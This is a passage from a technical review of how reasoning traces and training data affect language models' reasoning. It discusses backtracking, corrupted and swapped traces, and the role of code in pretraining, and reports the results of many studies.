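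> Cookies per person: (go back). Dozens of cookies: 4 × 2 = 8. Total cookies: 8 × 12 = 96. Cookies per person: 96 ÷ 16 = 6.

Every model trained on the same number of tokens, so training text with more mistakes contained fewer problems. Ye and colleagues also tried fake mistakes, which are easier to generate. The program took a later step from the same solution and inserted it too early, without checking whether it was wrong at that point. The table gives accuracy on problems with 23 operations; the training problems had at most 15.

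| Chance of an inserted mistake at each step | Real mistakes | Fake mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 78.3 | 78.3 |
| 5% | 78.8 | 79.5 |
| 10% | 81.7 | 88.3 |
| 20% | 88.3 | 82.7 |
| 50% | 94.5 | 54.7 |

Real mistakes in the training text helped more as they became more frequent. Fake mistakes helped in small numbers but did great harm at 50%, perhaps because many of them were valid steps that were then rejected.

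The models still usually wrote correct steps, because a correct step was the most likely continuation in the training text. When trained on text with real mistakes at a rate of 20%, they went back fewer than 0.3 times per problem on average. It was unnecessary to hide the mistakes from the loss so that the models learned only from the corrections.

The timing of this training mattered. Ye and colleagues took a model pretrained on error-free solutions and fine-tuned it on corrected mistakes with LoRA, a method that saves computation by leaving the original parameters unchanged and training a small number of new ones. Accuracy hardly improved, and in some versions it fell. Fine-tuning the whole model improved accuracy, but it used as much text as the pretraining. They concluded that corrections should be included in the pretraining data.

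That seems to conflict with the success of priming Llama on 1,000 examples. One possible reason is that Llama had already been trained on varied human writing, presumably including some corrections, while the models of Ye and colleagues had been trained only on perfect solutions. Llama also went through reinforcement learning afterwards, which allowed it to practise. Model size may matter too, since *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) notes that early results of this kind came only from models with 124 million parameters.

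Developers can generate mistakes for ordinary problems, though they can't insert them as neatly. *LEMMA* (2025) describes a set of 88,900 solutions to GSM8K and MATH problems that contain an error and its correction. Some solutions fix the error and continue, and others restart from the beginning.

### The number of wrong turns

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Backtracking is Enough?*, supplied the comparison that was missing from the priming experiment. For three kinds of puzzle, they used search programs or hand-written rules to produce solutions with a chosen number of wrong turns. A Countdown solution with one backtrack might be:

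> 30 − 25 = 5. 5 + 4 = 9. 9 × 3 = 27, which is not 32. Go back to 5. 5 + 3 = 8. 8 × 4 = 32.

The version with no backtracks keeps only the calculations that lead to 32. The researchers trained each model on one version, then used reinforcement learning on the same kind of puzzle. Besides Countdown and Sudoku, they used Arc-1D, in which the model gets examples of how a row of coloured cells changes and has to apply the same rule to a new row. The table shows the percentage of puzzles solved.

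| Puzzle and model | No backtracks | One | Two (five in Sudoku) | Three (ten in Sudoku) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arc-1D, Qwen2.5-3B | 90.1 | 86.9 | 86.1 | 84.8 |
| Arc-1D, Qwen2.5-7B | 94.1 | 92.1 | 89.3 | 91.4 |
| Arc-1D, Llama-3.2-3B | 91.5 | 85.3 | 87.2 | 82.6 |
| Countdown, Qwen2.5-3B | 38.9 | 69.7 | 60.8 | 32.4 |
| Countdown, Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 59.4 | 57.7 | 31.4 |
| Countdown, Llama-3.2-3B | 37.6 | 63.0 | 48.2 | 44.4 |
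| Sudoku, Qwen2.5-3B | 14.4 | 0.0 | 28.9 | 0.0 |
| Sudoku, Qwen2.5-7B | 11.8 | 20.8 | 32.1 | 28.0 |
| Sudoku, Llama-3.2-3B | 9.6 | 23.4 | 25.2 | 26.9 |

On Countdown, training on solutions with one backtrack raised all three models' scores by 21 to 31 points over training on solutions with real arithmetic but no backtracks. This is good evidence that backtracking itself helps in this game. Output length also differed, with the smaller Qwen model averaging 109 tokens without backtracks and 796 with one. But the version with three backtracks averaged almost as many, at 745 tokens, and scored only 32.4%. The same model reached 47.9% with reinforcement learning and no fine-tuning, so fine-tuning on text with too few or too many backtracks was worse than no fine-tuning.

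Cai and colleagues conclude that harder puzzles need more backtracks. Their results fit that conclusion, but they cover only three puzzles, and the smaller Qwen model originally solved less than 2% of each. The two scores of zero on Sudoku look more like failed training runs than a real effect of one or ten backtracks.

They also confirmed that solutions with wrong answers can be useful. On most of their puzzles, fine-tuning a model on its own incorrect attempts prepared it for later training about as well as fine-tuning it on its correct ones. When they instead paired each puzzle with the solution to a different one, later training barely worked.

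The only test on competition mathematics was small. A recent Qwen model rewrote the solutions in MATH to include one error and a recovery, and a model with 0.5 billion parameters was trained on either the rewritten solutions or the originals. After reinforcement learning, it scored 25.7% with the rewritten solutions and 20.8% with the originals. Some of the gain may have come from the stronger model's explanations, because that model did not rewrite the solutions used for comparison.

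*To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues, 2025) shows the danger of learning a bad search more clearly. The researchers trained some small models from scratch on the complete record of a search program, including dead ends, and others on only the successful path. They gave both kinds of model the same amount of computation to make the test fair. A backtracking model wrote one long search, while a direct model wrote many short answers and passed if any was correct.

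The backtracking model did better than the direct model on Sudoku but worse on Countdown. On Countdown, it had copied the program's inefficient search, and making it larger did not help. Leaving one intermediate step out of the training searches brought it roughly level with the direct model.

Reinforcement learning changed the result. The backtracking model found better ways to search and solved nearly 70% of the test puzzles, compared with 57% for the original program. The direct model became more accurate on its first attempt, but its answers became less varied, so extra attempts helped less. Text with backtracking may therefore be more valuable as a starting point for reinforcement learning than as something to imitate. The comparison also favours the direct model by counting a puzzle as solved if any attempt is correct. This requires a way to recognise the correct answer, which is easy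 in both puzzles but not in an exam.

### Which behaviours survive

When Gandhi and colleagues primed Llama with all four behaviours, reinforcement learning increased backtracking and verification but reduced subgoal setting and backward chaining. Subgoal setting and backward chaining each persisted when the priming set combined them only with backtracking, so they had some use.

The choice of puzzles may have contributed. Backward chaining helps most when the solution ends in a multiplication, as in 32 = 8 × 4. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, point out that the usual way of generating Countdown puzzles makes multiplication and division only about a tenth as likely to appear as addition and subtraction. If most solutions are sums and differences, a model can do well by trying combinations and checking the total.

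Training on a wider range of tasks had a different effect. In *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026), reinforcement learning raised the share of all four behaviours among the model's reasoning steps. Verification made up 8.1% of the steps after training, compared with 5.3% before, while backtracking grew only slightly, to 6.4% from 5.6%. Subgoal setting almost tripled but was still rare, at 1.4%, and backward chaining, which the model had hardly used before, reached 1.0%. These figures are descriptive and do not show that the behaviours made the model more accurate. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) has a similar list of four common reasoning skills, with enumeration (considering several cases) instead of backward chaining.

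Some models can start checking their work more without new training text. In *From P(y|x) to P(y)*, Tan, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B with a form of reinforcement learning that only makes wrong solutions less likely. After 20 steps, the model wrote 6.5 times as many reflections and 15 times as many changes of approach as before, habits it must have acquired in earlier training. When ordinary reinforcement learning followed, the model averaged 57.5% over six mathematics tests, slightly above the 55.8% it reached with ordinary reinforcement learning alone.

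### Whether the checks find errors

If text with corrections teaches a model to correct itself, traces in which a check replaces a wrong answer with the right one should be more useful for training than traces in which every check confirms an answer that was already right. *First Try Matters* (2025) compares the two, using 6,000 problems with both kinds of trace for each. Models fine-tuned on different mixtures of them differed in accuracy by at most 1.7%.

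More reflection in the training traces raised accuracy, mainly because the models' first answers were right more often. The models became only slightly better at correcting wrong answers. A check that confirms an answer often repeats part of the solution, so it may simply give the model more mathematics to learn from.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing LLM Reasoning with Natural Language and Numerical Feedback*, also found that spontaneous verification, backtracking and backward chaining contributed little to a model's success on problems it could solve only after reinforcement learning. Of the problems that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model still failed after this training, it solved 7% when told that its solution was wrong and 55% when given a detailed critique from a language model, although such a critique can supply a missing idea as well as locate the error.

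These results are compatible with the large gains on Countdown, where a check only has to compare a total with the target. But checking a step in a geometry proof can be as hard as finding the step, and a model that makes an error because it lacks understanding may well miss it when checking.

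## Order and connection of steps compared with their correctness

On some puzzles, training on solutions with wrong answers prepared a model for reinforcement learning about as well as training on correct ones. The way steps connect may matter more than whether each one is correct. Researchers have tested this by changing the numbers in training traces, rearranging their steps or pairing them with the wrong problems. Two well-known experiments seem to disagree. In one, traces assembled from other problems' steps left a model worse at mathematics than before training, but in the other, whole traces from other problems worked as well as correct ones.

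### Damaging one property at a time

Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, argue that a model learns from the structure of a long trace and very little from the content of its steps. By structure they mean how the steps follow one another, including checks and changes of approach. Content is what is inside a step, such as its numbers, its result and words like "wait". The argument needs four premises:

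1. Fine-tuning on a fairly small number of long traces greatly improves a model's mathematics.
2. Most of the improvement survives damage to the content of the steps.
3. Little or none of it survives damage to their order and connection.
4. Changing the inside of a step leaves the structure intact, and rearranging whole steps leaves the content intact.

The conclusion depends on the fourth premise, which is implicit in the design. If shuffling also destroys content, the harm it causes does not show that structure is what matters.

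Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 17,000 of DeepSeek-R1's long reasoning traces in mathematics and coding. The model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 16.7% to 56.7%.

To test the second and third, they took 4,618 traces in which another reasoning model, QwQ-32B-Preview, solved a mathematics problem correctly. They fine-tuned a new copy of the same student on each damaged version of this set, using the same training settings.

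The changes to content were:

- Wrong answers: the researchers used an equal number of traces that ended in a wrong answer.
- Random digits: they replaced some or all of the digits with random ones, so a trace could contain "1 + 1 = 3".
- No keywords: they used GPT-4o-mini to find expressions such as "wait" and "let me think again", then removed them.

To change the structure, the researchers used Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to split each trace into steps at each self-check or change of direction. They then shuffled the steps, deleted them or replaced them with steps from other correct traces. They did not change the written solution that follows each trace.

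| Training text | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AMC 2023 | OlympiadBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 84.8 | 16.7 | 67.5 | 47.6 | 54.2 |
| Intact traces | 89.2 | 40.0 | 77.5 | 58.5 | 66.3 |
| Wrong final answers | 88.6 | 30.0 | 77.5 | 56.1 | 63.1 |
| 70% of digits random | 85.6 | 30.0 | 77.5 | 54.8 | 62.0 |
| All digits random | 5.4 | 0.0 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 2.7 |
| All keywords removed | 86.6 | 33.3 | 77.5 | 54.4 | 63.0 |
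| All steps shuffled | 81.8 | 23.3 | 70.0 | 49.1 | 56.1 |
| All steps deleted | 79.2 | 13.3 | 60.0 | 45.4 | 49.5 |
| All steps from other problems | 77.0 | 10.0 | 50.0 | 41.1 | 44.5 |
| Short solutions | 70.4 | 13.3 | 55.0 | 36.4 | 43.8 |

The paper reports the original model's average as 56.7, but the model's four scores average 54.2. Relative to 54.2, training on intact traces raised the average by about 12 points, and training on fully shuffled traces still raised it by about 2.

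The last row comes from a separate comparison, in which the student learned from ordinary short solutions in NuminaMath, a public collection. Its average fell by 10 points, and it wrote 687 tokens per AIME problem, compared with 15,902 after training on the intact long traces. Short solutions are normally coherent, so coherence alone does not make a text good training material for this model. We can't tell from this comparison which other property matters, because the short solutions differ from the long traces in length, authorship and the amount of checking. *Shape of Thought* (2025) suggests that how closely a text resembles what the student would write itself may also matter. In its experiments, training on model-written traces could work better than training on correct human-written solutions, even when the traces had wrong answers.

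### What each kind of damage changes

Wrong answers and missing keywords each removed about a quarter of the gain from intact traces, and replacing 70% of the digits with random ones removed slightly more than a third. Li and colleagues nevertheless describe the effect of these content changes as minimal. Some of the loss may be due to chance. Removing 20% of the keywords gave a lower average (62.3) than removing half (65.9) or all of them (63.0), so differences of about three points are hard to interpret.

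AIME makes the averages especially noisy. The paper's introduction contrasts a 3.3-point loss on AIME from randomising half the digits with a 13.3-point loss from shuffling two-thirds of the steps, but these are losses of one problem and four problems. MATH-500 is more reliable. On that benchmark, the model trained on fully shuffled traces solved 37 fewer problems than the one trained on intact traces, while the model trained on wrong answers solved only 3 fewer. Complete shuffling therefore does harm performance, although the size of that harm relative to other damage is uncertain.

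Less structural damage had a much smaller effect. When the researchers shuffled, deleted or replaced a third of the steps, the averages were 62.3, 62.3 and 63.7, about the same as for the content changes. At two-thirds, they fell to 57.2, 53.5 and 52.0. There is also no common scale for comparing damage to 70% of the digits with damage to 67% of the steps.

Random digits may do less damage to what a model learns than they do to the text. If a program replaces a fraction q of the digits with random ones, the original digit still appears with frequency

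1 − 0.9q,

since a random digit is the original one a tenth of the time. At 70%, the original digit appears 37% of the time and each of the other nine appears 7% of the time. The right digit is still the most likely one, so a model can learn to prefer it, much as models trained on corrected mistakes still usually wrote correct steps. In practice the task is harder than this calculation suggests, because the earlier digits the model reads are also unreliable.

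When every digit is random, the correct digit is no more likely to appear than any other, and the average score falls to 2.7. This drop shows that content matters once the corruption is severe enough, but it is a poor measure of how much correct reasoning matters. The student could solve most MATH-500 problems before training, so it must have lost an ability it already had. The near-zero scores suggest that the corruption also reached the final answers and taught the model to end with random numbers.

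A wrong final answer is weak evidence about the steps before it. Suppose a solver of the cookie problem writes 4 × 2 = 8, then 8 × 12 = 86, then 86 ÷ 16 = 5.375. Only the second calculation is wrong. The method is right, and each step uses the previous result. A single error would be an even smaller part of a trace several thousand tokens long.

*Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with more data. Qwen3-4B attempted 3,000 problems 16 times each, which gave 22,222 traces with correct answers and 25,778 with wrong ones. Across several student models, training only on the wrong traces gave 97.7% of the accuracy of training only on the correct traces, and 94.7% of the improvement. The students did not simply memorise the wrong answers. On the training problems themselves, the accuracy of one student trained on wrong traces rose by 21.5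 points, compared with 23.3 for the student trained on correct traces.

They conclude that distillation mainly teaches ways of reasoning, such as dividing up a problem and sustaining a long derivation. The result is good evidence that developers can use many traces they would normally discard. It does not show how many wrong steps a trace can contain and still be useful, because a trace with one error and a trace with fifty can both end in a wrong answer.

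Shuffling can also put a step before the result it depends on. A shuffled solution to the cookie problem might begin with 96 ÷ 16 = 6 and only later show that 8 × 12 = 96. The numbers are the same, but a model trained on this text learns to write 96 before calculating it. The multiplication comes too late to help the model produce 96, so part of the harm may come from missing information rather than from the disorder itself.

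The outputs fit this explanation. Over 92% of the responses from a model trained on shuffled traces began with a phrase like "Wait" or "Alternatively", before there was anything to reconsider. Models trained on steps from other problems wrote "Case 2" without a "Case 1". *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) proposes using a similar effect to keep competitors from copying traces. Its method moves each intermediate conclusion ahead of its derivation. People can still follow the reordered trace, but it should be hard for a student model to imitate.

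Order matters much less when a model only reads a trace. In *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026), models extracted answers from finished traces, and randomly reordering the lines lowered their accuracy by less than half a point. A finished trace already contains all the results, often including the final answer, whereas a model writing a trace can use only the results it has written so far.

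The fourth premise is false because reordering steps also changes what a model can learn from each one. Li and colleagues' results support the narrower claim that a model can learn from long traces with many local errors, as long as most steps still follow from what comes before them.

### Search traces from the wrong maze

Even this narrower claim seems too strong given the results in *Beyond Semantics*. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained small models, with about 380 million parameters, to find a path through a maze on a 30-by-30 grid. The models started from random parameter values, with no earlier training on mazes or language.

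The training traces came from A*, a standard search algorithm. A* keeps an open list of cells to explore and a closed list of cells it has explored. It gives each cell n the score

f(n) = g(n) + h(n),

where g(n) is the number of moves from the start and h(n) is the horizontal plus vertical distance to the goal. The algorithm repeatedly takes the open cell with the lowest score, moves it to the closed list and adds its free neighbours to the open list, until it reaches the goal. For a tiny maze with its start at (1, 1) and its goal at (3, 1), the trace could be:

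```
create 1 1 c0 c2
close  1 1 c0 c2
create 2 1 c1 c1
create 1 2 c1 c3
close  2 1 c1 c1
create 3 1 c2 c0
close  3 1 c2 c0
```

Each line gives a cell's position, then g and h. The answer comes after the trace and is a path from (1, 1) through (2, 1) to (3, 1). A program can check a trace by replaying it line by line and rejecting any move that breaks the rules, such as exploring a wall.

The researchers made three training sets of 500,000 mazes. The first had only mazes and paths, and the second also had the correct A* traces. In the third, they randomly shuffled the traces among the mazes, so a model read a maze, then a search of a different maze, then the correct path for the original maze. The table shows the percentage of valid paths on 1,000 test mazes of each kind. Wilson's algorithm generated the training mazes, which have no loops. Kruskal and depth-first mazes also have no loops,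 while "drunkard" mazes look more like caves.

| Training text | Wilson | Kruskal | Depth-first | Drunkard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 10.0 | 6.9 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Correct traces | 79.9 | 83.2 | 54.0 | 0.0 |
| Swapped traces | 83.3 | 85.0 | 52.6 | 11.7 |

The model trained on swapped traces never wrote a valid trace, yet it did about as well as the one trained on correct traces. When the training mazes instead had randomly placed walls, the model trained on swapped traces did clearly better, solving 89.1% of new mazes of that kind compared with 56.2% for the model trained on correct traces. A second pair of training runs gave 86.8% and 64.9%.

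Part of the advantage may come from how the models failed. About 31% of the traces from the model trained on correct searches of these random-wall mazes contained malformed text, compared with 4% for the model trained on swapped searches. The models trained on correct traces also often reached the length limit without giving a valid path, as the proof-writing models did on deep logic problems.

The researchers then swapped only some of the traces in a smaller set of 50,000 Wilson mazes. Accuracy was 64.7%, 61.8% and 60.0% with a quarter, half and three-quarters of the traces swapped, and higher with either none or all of them swapped. Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that a trace's consistency matters more than its meaning. When every trace belongs to another maze, a model can learn a single procedure, which is to write a typical search and then find the path from the maze itself, whereas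 a mixture requires it to learn two incompatible procedures.

*On the Bias of Next-Token Predictors Toward Systematically Inefficient Reasoning* (2025) reports a similar pattern for shortest-path problems. With the same number of training tokens, very inefficient traces worked well and traces of intermediate efficiency worked poorly. The paper's explanation, based on how confidently the models could predict the next token, is plausible, but the dip in the maze results could have a simpler cause. In a half-swapped set, only 25,000 mazes have correct traces, so a model has fewer examples of each kind to learn from. Training on 25,000 mazes with only correct traces would show how much of the dip comes from having fewer examples.

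It is also unclear why a search of the wrong maze helps at all. *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (2026) distinguishes two ways traces could help. They could contain useful facts and intermediate results, or the extra tokens could give the model more computation before it answers. A swapped trace contains no results about the maze in question, so only the second explanation could apply. A swapped trace could also help during training, because every line is a correct example of neighbouring cells and distances on a grid, and the answers-only model had far fewer tokens to learn this from. A training set with placeholder tokens, like the control in the Countdown experiments, would help to separate the effect of extra computation from this training effect.

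A larger experiment in the appendix to *Beyond Semantics* had different results. Valmeekam and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an already pretrained model, on 50,000 Wilson mazes with A* traces written as English sentences.

| Training text | Wilson | Depth-first | Drunkard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 1.3 | 1.3 | 14.5 |
| Answers only | 99.7 | 78.2 | 61.5 |
| Correct traces | 100.0 | 99.3 | 53.4 |
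| Swapped traces | 98.0 | 76.6 | 38.1 |

Valmeekam and colleagues regard these results as largely consistent with the earlier ones, since training on swapped traces greatly improved the original model. But training on answers alone also greatly improved it, and swapped traces did slightly worse than answers alone on two kinds of maze and much worse on the third. On depth-first mazes, correct traces did over 20 points better than either. There is therefore no sign that traces from the wrong maze helped this model. The researchers note that Qwen3-8B may have seen maze problems in pretraining, which would explain why it needed so little help.

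### Swapped and scrambled traces in arithmetic

Some of the same researchers later tested swapped traces on mathematics in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026). The paper uses the computer-generated word problems on which Ye and colleagues had tested corrected mistakes. Each sentence of a solution defines one quantity and calculates it from earlier ones. All arithmetic is modulo 23, so the answer is a whole number from 0 to 22. The program that generates each problem also records which quantities depend on which, so another program can check every step of a model's solution.

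They trained models with 124 million parameters from scratch on problems with up to 15 operations. Besides swapping whole traces, they shuffled together the tokens in the first 10%, 30% or more of the sentences in some traces and left the remaining sentences intact. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. A model that always answers 0 would score about 15%.

| Training trace | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 | 23 |
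|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0 | 98.8 | 83.3 | 58.0 |
| First 10% scrambled | 99.9 | 98.5 | 83.9 | 60.1 |
| First 30% scrambled | 98.6 | 74.9 | 43.5 | 27.8 |
| All scrambled | 66.6 | 4.8 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| No trace | 87.6 | 24.7 | 18.0 | 17.7 |
| From another problem | 81.7 | 19.9 | 16.5 | 17.4 |

The swapped traces contributed nothing to the high score in the first column, where most problems are short, because a model trained without any trace did better. Both models answered nearly every problem with up to four operations, which they could evidently solve without written steps. At ten operations, the model without traces was right 58% of the time and the model with swapped traces 37% of the time. At 20 operations, neither did much better than always answering 0, while the model with correct traces scored 83%. Choosing swapped traces with the right number of operations made no difference.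 A second training run of each swapped and scrambled model gave the same ranking.

These results are evidence against extra computation as a general explanation for why traces help. A swapped trace has as many tokens as a correct one, but it did not help on long calculations. *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* also concludes that content matters rather than length.

The scrambled traces show that text can be useful even when it is unreadable. A model trained with 30% of the sentences scrambled wrote a jumble followed by normal sentences, and its solutions never passed the check. Yet on problems with 15 operations it answered correctly 75% of the time, three times as often as the model without a trace. The jumble contains the names and values from the missing sentences, so later steps may be able to use them even out of order. The benefit disappeared as the scrambled part grew.

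### Short traces in question answering

In *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) tested incorrect traces on three collections of questions about a supplied text: CoTemp QA, MARCO (real search queries) and bAbI (simple reasoning exercises). A CoTemp QA question might ask which other employer a person had while working for a certain university. The correct trace names the type of time relation, such as "during", and copies the relevant sentence from the text. A program made the incorrect version by choosing the wrong relation and an irrelevant sentence but keeping the right answer.

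| Questions and model | Answers only | Correct traces | Incorrect traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoTemp QA, Qwen3-1.7B | 60.3 | 52.9 | 63.9 |
| CoTemp QA, Llama-3.2-1B | 44.7 | 39.6 | 45.6 |
| CoTemp QA, Llama-3.1-8B | 82.9 | 82.0 | 79.3 |
| MARCO, Qwen3-1.7B | 3.4 | 26.3 | 20.3 |
| MARCO, Llama-3.2-1B | 33.4 | 33.7 | 28.9 |
| bAbI, Qwen3-1.7B | 97.9 | 94.4 | 95.2 |
| bAbI, Llama-3.2-1B | 96.5 | 94.4 | 86.2 |

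Correct traces did better than incorrect ones in four of the seven comparisons. Bhambri and colleagues rightly conclude that correct traces do not guarantee better answers. They also suggest that models learn the pattern of a trace and ignore its meaning, but these data make that harder to support. Training on answers alone worked at least as well as training on correct traces in all but one or two cases, so there was mostly no benefit from the traces to explain. Finding one sentence in a text also takes little calculation. The researchers themselves limit their findings to this kind of question answering.

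### Whether traces carry meaning

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use the maze and question-answering results to argue more broadly that people should stop reading a model's trace as a record of its thinking. In their view, the tokens may help the model even if they don't mean the same thing to it as to a reader, and a readable trace may only imitate human writing. They rely partly on the traces with random digits from Li and colleagues. That experiment supports them only in part, because traces made of unrelated steps left the same student worse than before training.

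This position is compatible with traces that carry information. *State over Tokens* (2025) distinguishes the tokens of a trace, which store intermediate states of a calculation, from the English text that a person reads in them. For example, a model could use the scrambled word problems even though a person would struggle to read them.

There is good evidence that traces from trained reasoning models contain information about the problem. When Cheng and colleagues gave weaker models another model's complete trace, the weaker models' accuracy on AIME came within 0.2 points of that model's own. On logic puzzles, weaker models that could continue a partial trace first reached the right solution when the trace contained, on average, only 38% of the solution's parts. A trace unrelated to the problem could hardly have this effect. But neither result shows that the model that wrote the trace found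 its answer the way the trace describes.

A model trained only on correct traces can still produce invalid ones. Puduppully and colleagues found that 0.5% of such a model's right answers followed an invalid trace at 15 operations, and 31.6% did at 23 operations. Many of these traces were invalid only in a narrow sense, though. In 234 of the 750 cases, the error did not change the value, for instance because a step used the wrong quantity that happened to have the right value. In another 119, a later step multiplied a wrong value by zero. In 352, the program could not parse the trace.

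Traces that are easier for people to follow can also be less useful for training a student model. Bhambri and colleagues asked 100 people to rate different kinds of trace. Participants found R1's long traces the hardest to follow and the short rule-based ones the easiest. Yet most of the student models were most accurate when trained on R1's traces and least accurate when trained on the rule-based ones.

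### How both results can hold

Training on steps from other problems harmed Li and colleagues' student model, while Valmeekam and colleagues' small models did well after training on whole traces from other mazes. One difference is that a swapped maze trace still follows the rules of A*, so it is coherent even though it is about the wrong problem. When steps come from many different problems, they also no longer follow from one another. Li and colleagues did not test whole traces from other problems, so their results don't show whether coherence would have been enough.

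The student models also differed in what they could do before training. The maze models began with no abilities, so any text about grids could teach them something, whereas Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct could already solve most MATH-500 problems, and training on disconnected text could teach it harmful patterns. This explanation fits the result for Qwen3-8B, which gained no more from swapped traces than from answers alone.

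But these differences do not explain the results on word problems, because those experiments also trained small models from scratch on whole traces in a uniform, formal style, and training on swapped traces gave worse results than training without traces. Puduppully and colleagues suggest that the deciding factor is the number of successive operations. Unfamiliar mazes have a different layout on the same grid, while harder word problems require a longer calculation, which a model cannot finish without writing down real intermediate results.

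The form of the answer may also matter. A path through a maze is itself a series of small steps, and the model can use the steps it has already written to choose the next one. Qwen3-8B solved nearly all Wilson mazes this way without a reasoning trace. The answer to a word problem is a single number, so a model without a useful trace has to do the whole calculation at once. Competition problems also usually have a short answer that requires a long calculation, so the word problems are a better guide to mathematics than the mazes.

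An experiment to compare all these explanations would use the word problems, because a program can damage a solution precisely and check the result. It would train a pretrained model and a new one on the same problems, with several runs and the same number of tokens for each version of the traces. The versions would include correct traces, whole traces from other problems, traces with single steps from other problems, and placeholder tokens. There would also be two shuffled versions, one that keeps every step after the steps it depends on and one that puts some steps before them.

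Two more versions would separate correctness from connection. In both, a program would insert one random arithmetic error into each trace. In the first version, every later step would use the wrong result, so many numbers would be wrong but each step would follow from the last. In the second, the later steps would use the correct result, so only one number would be wrong but the reasoning would contain a break. If connection matters more than correctness, the first version should be better training data.

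## Program code as a source of reasoning structure

A working program has to put its steps in an order that works. The cookie problem takes three lines of Python:

```
dozens = 4 * 2
cookies = dozens * 12
per_person = cookies / 16
```

Swapping the first two lines makes the program try to use a value that does not exist yet, so it stops with an error. Most published programs have run successfully at some point, so training on them exposes a model to a huge number of steps that connect properly. Many researchers have concluded that models learn to reason from code, even about problems that involve no programming.

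According to *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?* (Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen, 2024), the idea that training on code helps language models reason comes partly from Fu and Khot, who speculated in 2022 that code was behind some of the progress between two generations of OpenAI's GPT-3 models. Developers have acted on this idea. Meta, for example, increased the share of code in its pretraining text from 4.5% for Llama 2 to 17% for Llama 3.

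### The early evidence

*At Which Training Stage Does Code Data Help LLMs Reasoning?* (Ma, Yu and colleagues, 2023) compared two models with 2.6 billion parameters. One was trained on 100 gigabytes of mostly Chinese text, and the other on a similar collection plus 50 gigabytes of Python files. The model trained with code did better on all four general reasoning tests, by 0.1 to 4.5 percentage points. The largest gain was on a logic test, where the models scored 36.36% and 40.90%, which correspond to 8 and 9 correct answers out of 22.

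None of the tests was about mathematics. As Petty and colleagues point out, the model with code was also trained on more tokens (about 42 billion, compared with about 26.5 billion for the other), so it may have done better just because of the extra training.

In *To Code, or Not To Code?*, Aryabumi, Su and colleagues (2025) fixed that problem by giving every model the same number of tokens. They trained a baseline on 400 billion tokens of text, excluding GitHub and the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. For the first half of training, they gave a second model only code and a third an equal mix of code and text. Both then trained on text with 10% code for the second half. On 11 tests of reasoning in ordinary language, such as choosing the right ending for a story, the baseline averaged 49.0%, the model that started with code 53.3%, and the one that started with the mix 53.0%.

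Most of this advantage disappeared after all three models went through the same final stage of training on 40 billion tokens of selected text, a fifth of it code. The baseline then averaged 54.1%, the model that started with the mix 54.9%, and the model that started with code 52.1%. Including a little code in the final stage, along with other good text, seems to have helped about as much as starting with a lot of code. These tests did not include mathematics either.

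The study's code data included markup languages such as HTML, CSS and Markdown, which describe how a page should look. These made up a fifth of the code that the code-first model read in the first half of its training. A Markdown file is often a page of ordinary explanation with a few symbols for headings and lists. In a separate experiment with models trained only on code data, Aryabumi and colleagues found that replacing 20% of the code with markup raised language reasoning performance by 2.8% in relative terms. Replacing 15% with GitHub issues, Stack Exchange threads and notebooks raised it by 6.3%.

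A model trained only on programs would probably benefit from almost any prose, so this result doesn't necessarily show that the explanations around code are more useful than the code. The quality of the code also mattered, since the largest gain, 9%, came from replacing 10% of the code with formally verified synthetic Python problems.

Petty and colleagues trained models with 374 million parameters on mixtures of web text and code, with five training runs for each mixture. When they fixed the total training data at 132 billion tokens, accuracy on multi-digit arithmetic rose until code made up 40% to 50% of the mixture, then tended to fall. The effect was larger for longer numbers. Arithmetic also improved modestly when they added code without removing any text. Scores on some tests of general knowledge and language fell.

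This is the best early evidence that code helps with anything mathematical, but the test was easy to exploit. One question gives seven choices for 68,824 × 42,716, including "banana" and "house", and only two of the seven have a possible number of digits and the right last digit. A model could improve by learning to recognize plausible products, without becoming much better at multiplication.

### Removing standalone programs

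Zhao and colleagues separated programs from the text around them in their experiments. Their collection has about 10 trillion tokens in seven domains: web pages, code, code mixed with natural language, mathematics, Wikipedia, books and multilingual text. A document belongs to the code domain if its purpose is to solve a programming problem and code makes up more than 60% of it, not counting comments and boilerplate. Most of these documents come from GitHub, and the researchers removed their comments and explanations. Notebooks, question-and-answer pages, Markdown documents and HTML fragments went into the mixed domain. The three-line cookie program would count as code by itself, but as mixed text in a lesson about division.

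The researchers trained one model on all seven domains and another without the code domain. They kept the total number of tokens the same by taking proportionally more from the other six. Both were mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many small subnetworks (experts) and sends each token to only a few of them.

As expected, the model without code was much worse at programming, but it was better at mathematics. Averaged over the mathematics tests, the model with code scored 14.38% lower in relative terms. It scored 22.64% lower on MATH, 47.16% lower on OlympiadBench and 71.53% lower on Minerva Math, but 0.4% higher on GSM8K. Zhao and colleagues conclude that standalone programs compete with difficult mathematics for a limited training budget. They suggest that the gains in earlier studies came partly from mixed text that those studies had counted as code.

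A simpler explanation is that the model without code read more mathematics. If code makes up a fraction c of the training text, removing it in this way multiplies every other domain by

1 / (1 − c).

For example, if code were 20% of the text and mathematics 10%, removing the code would raise the share of mathematics by a quarter, to 12.5%. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge in their appendix that including code leaves less room for mathematics. They could have tested whether code does any further harm by replacing it only with web pages, which would have kept the amount of mathematics the same.

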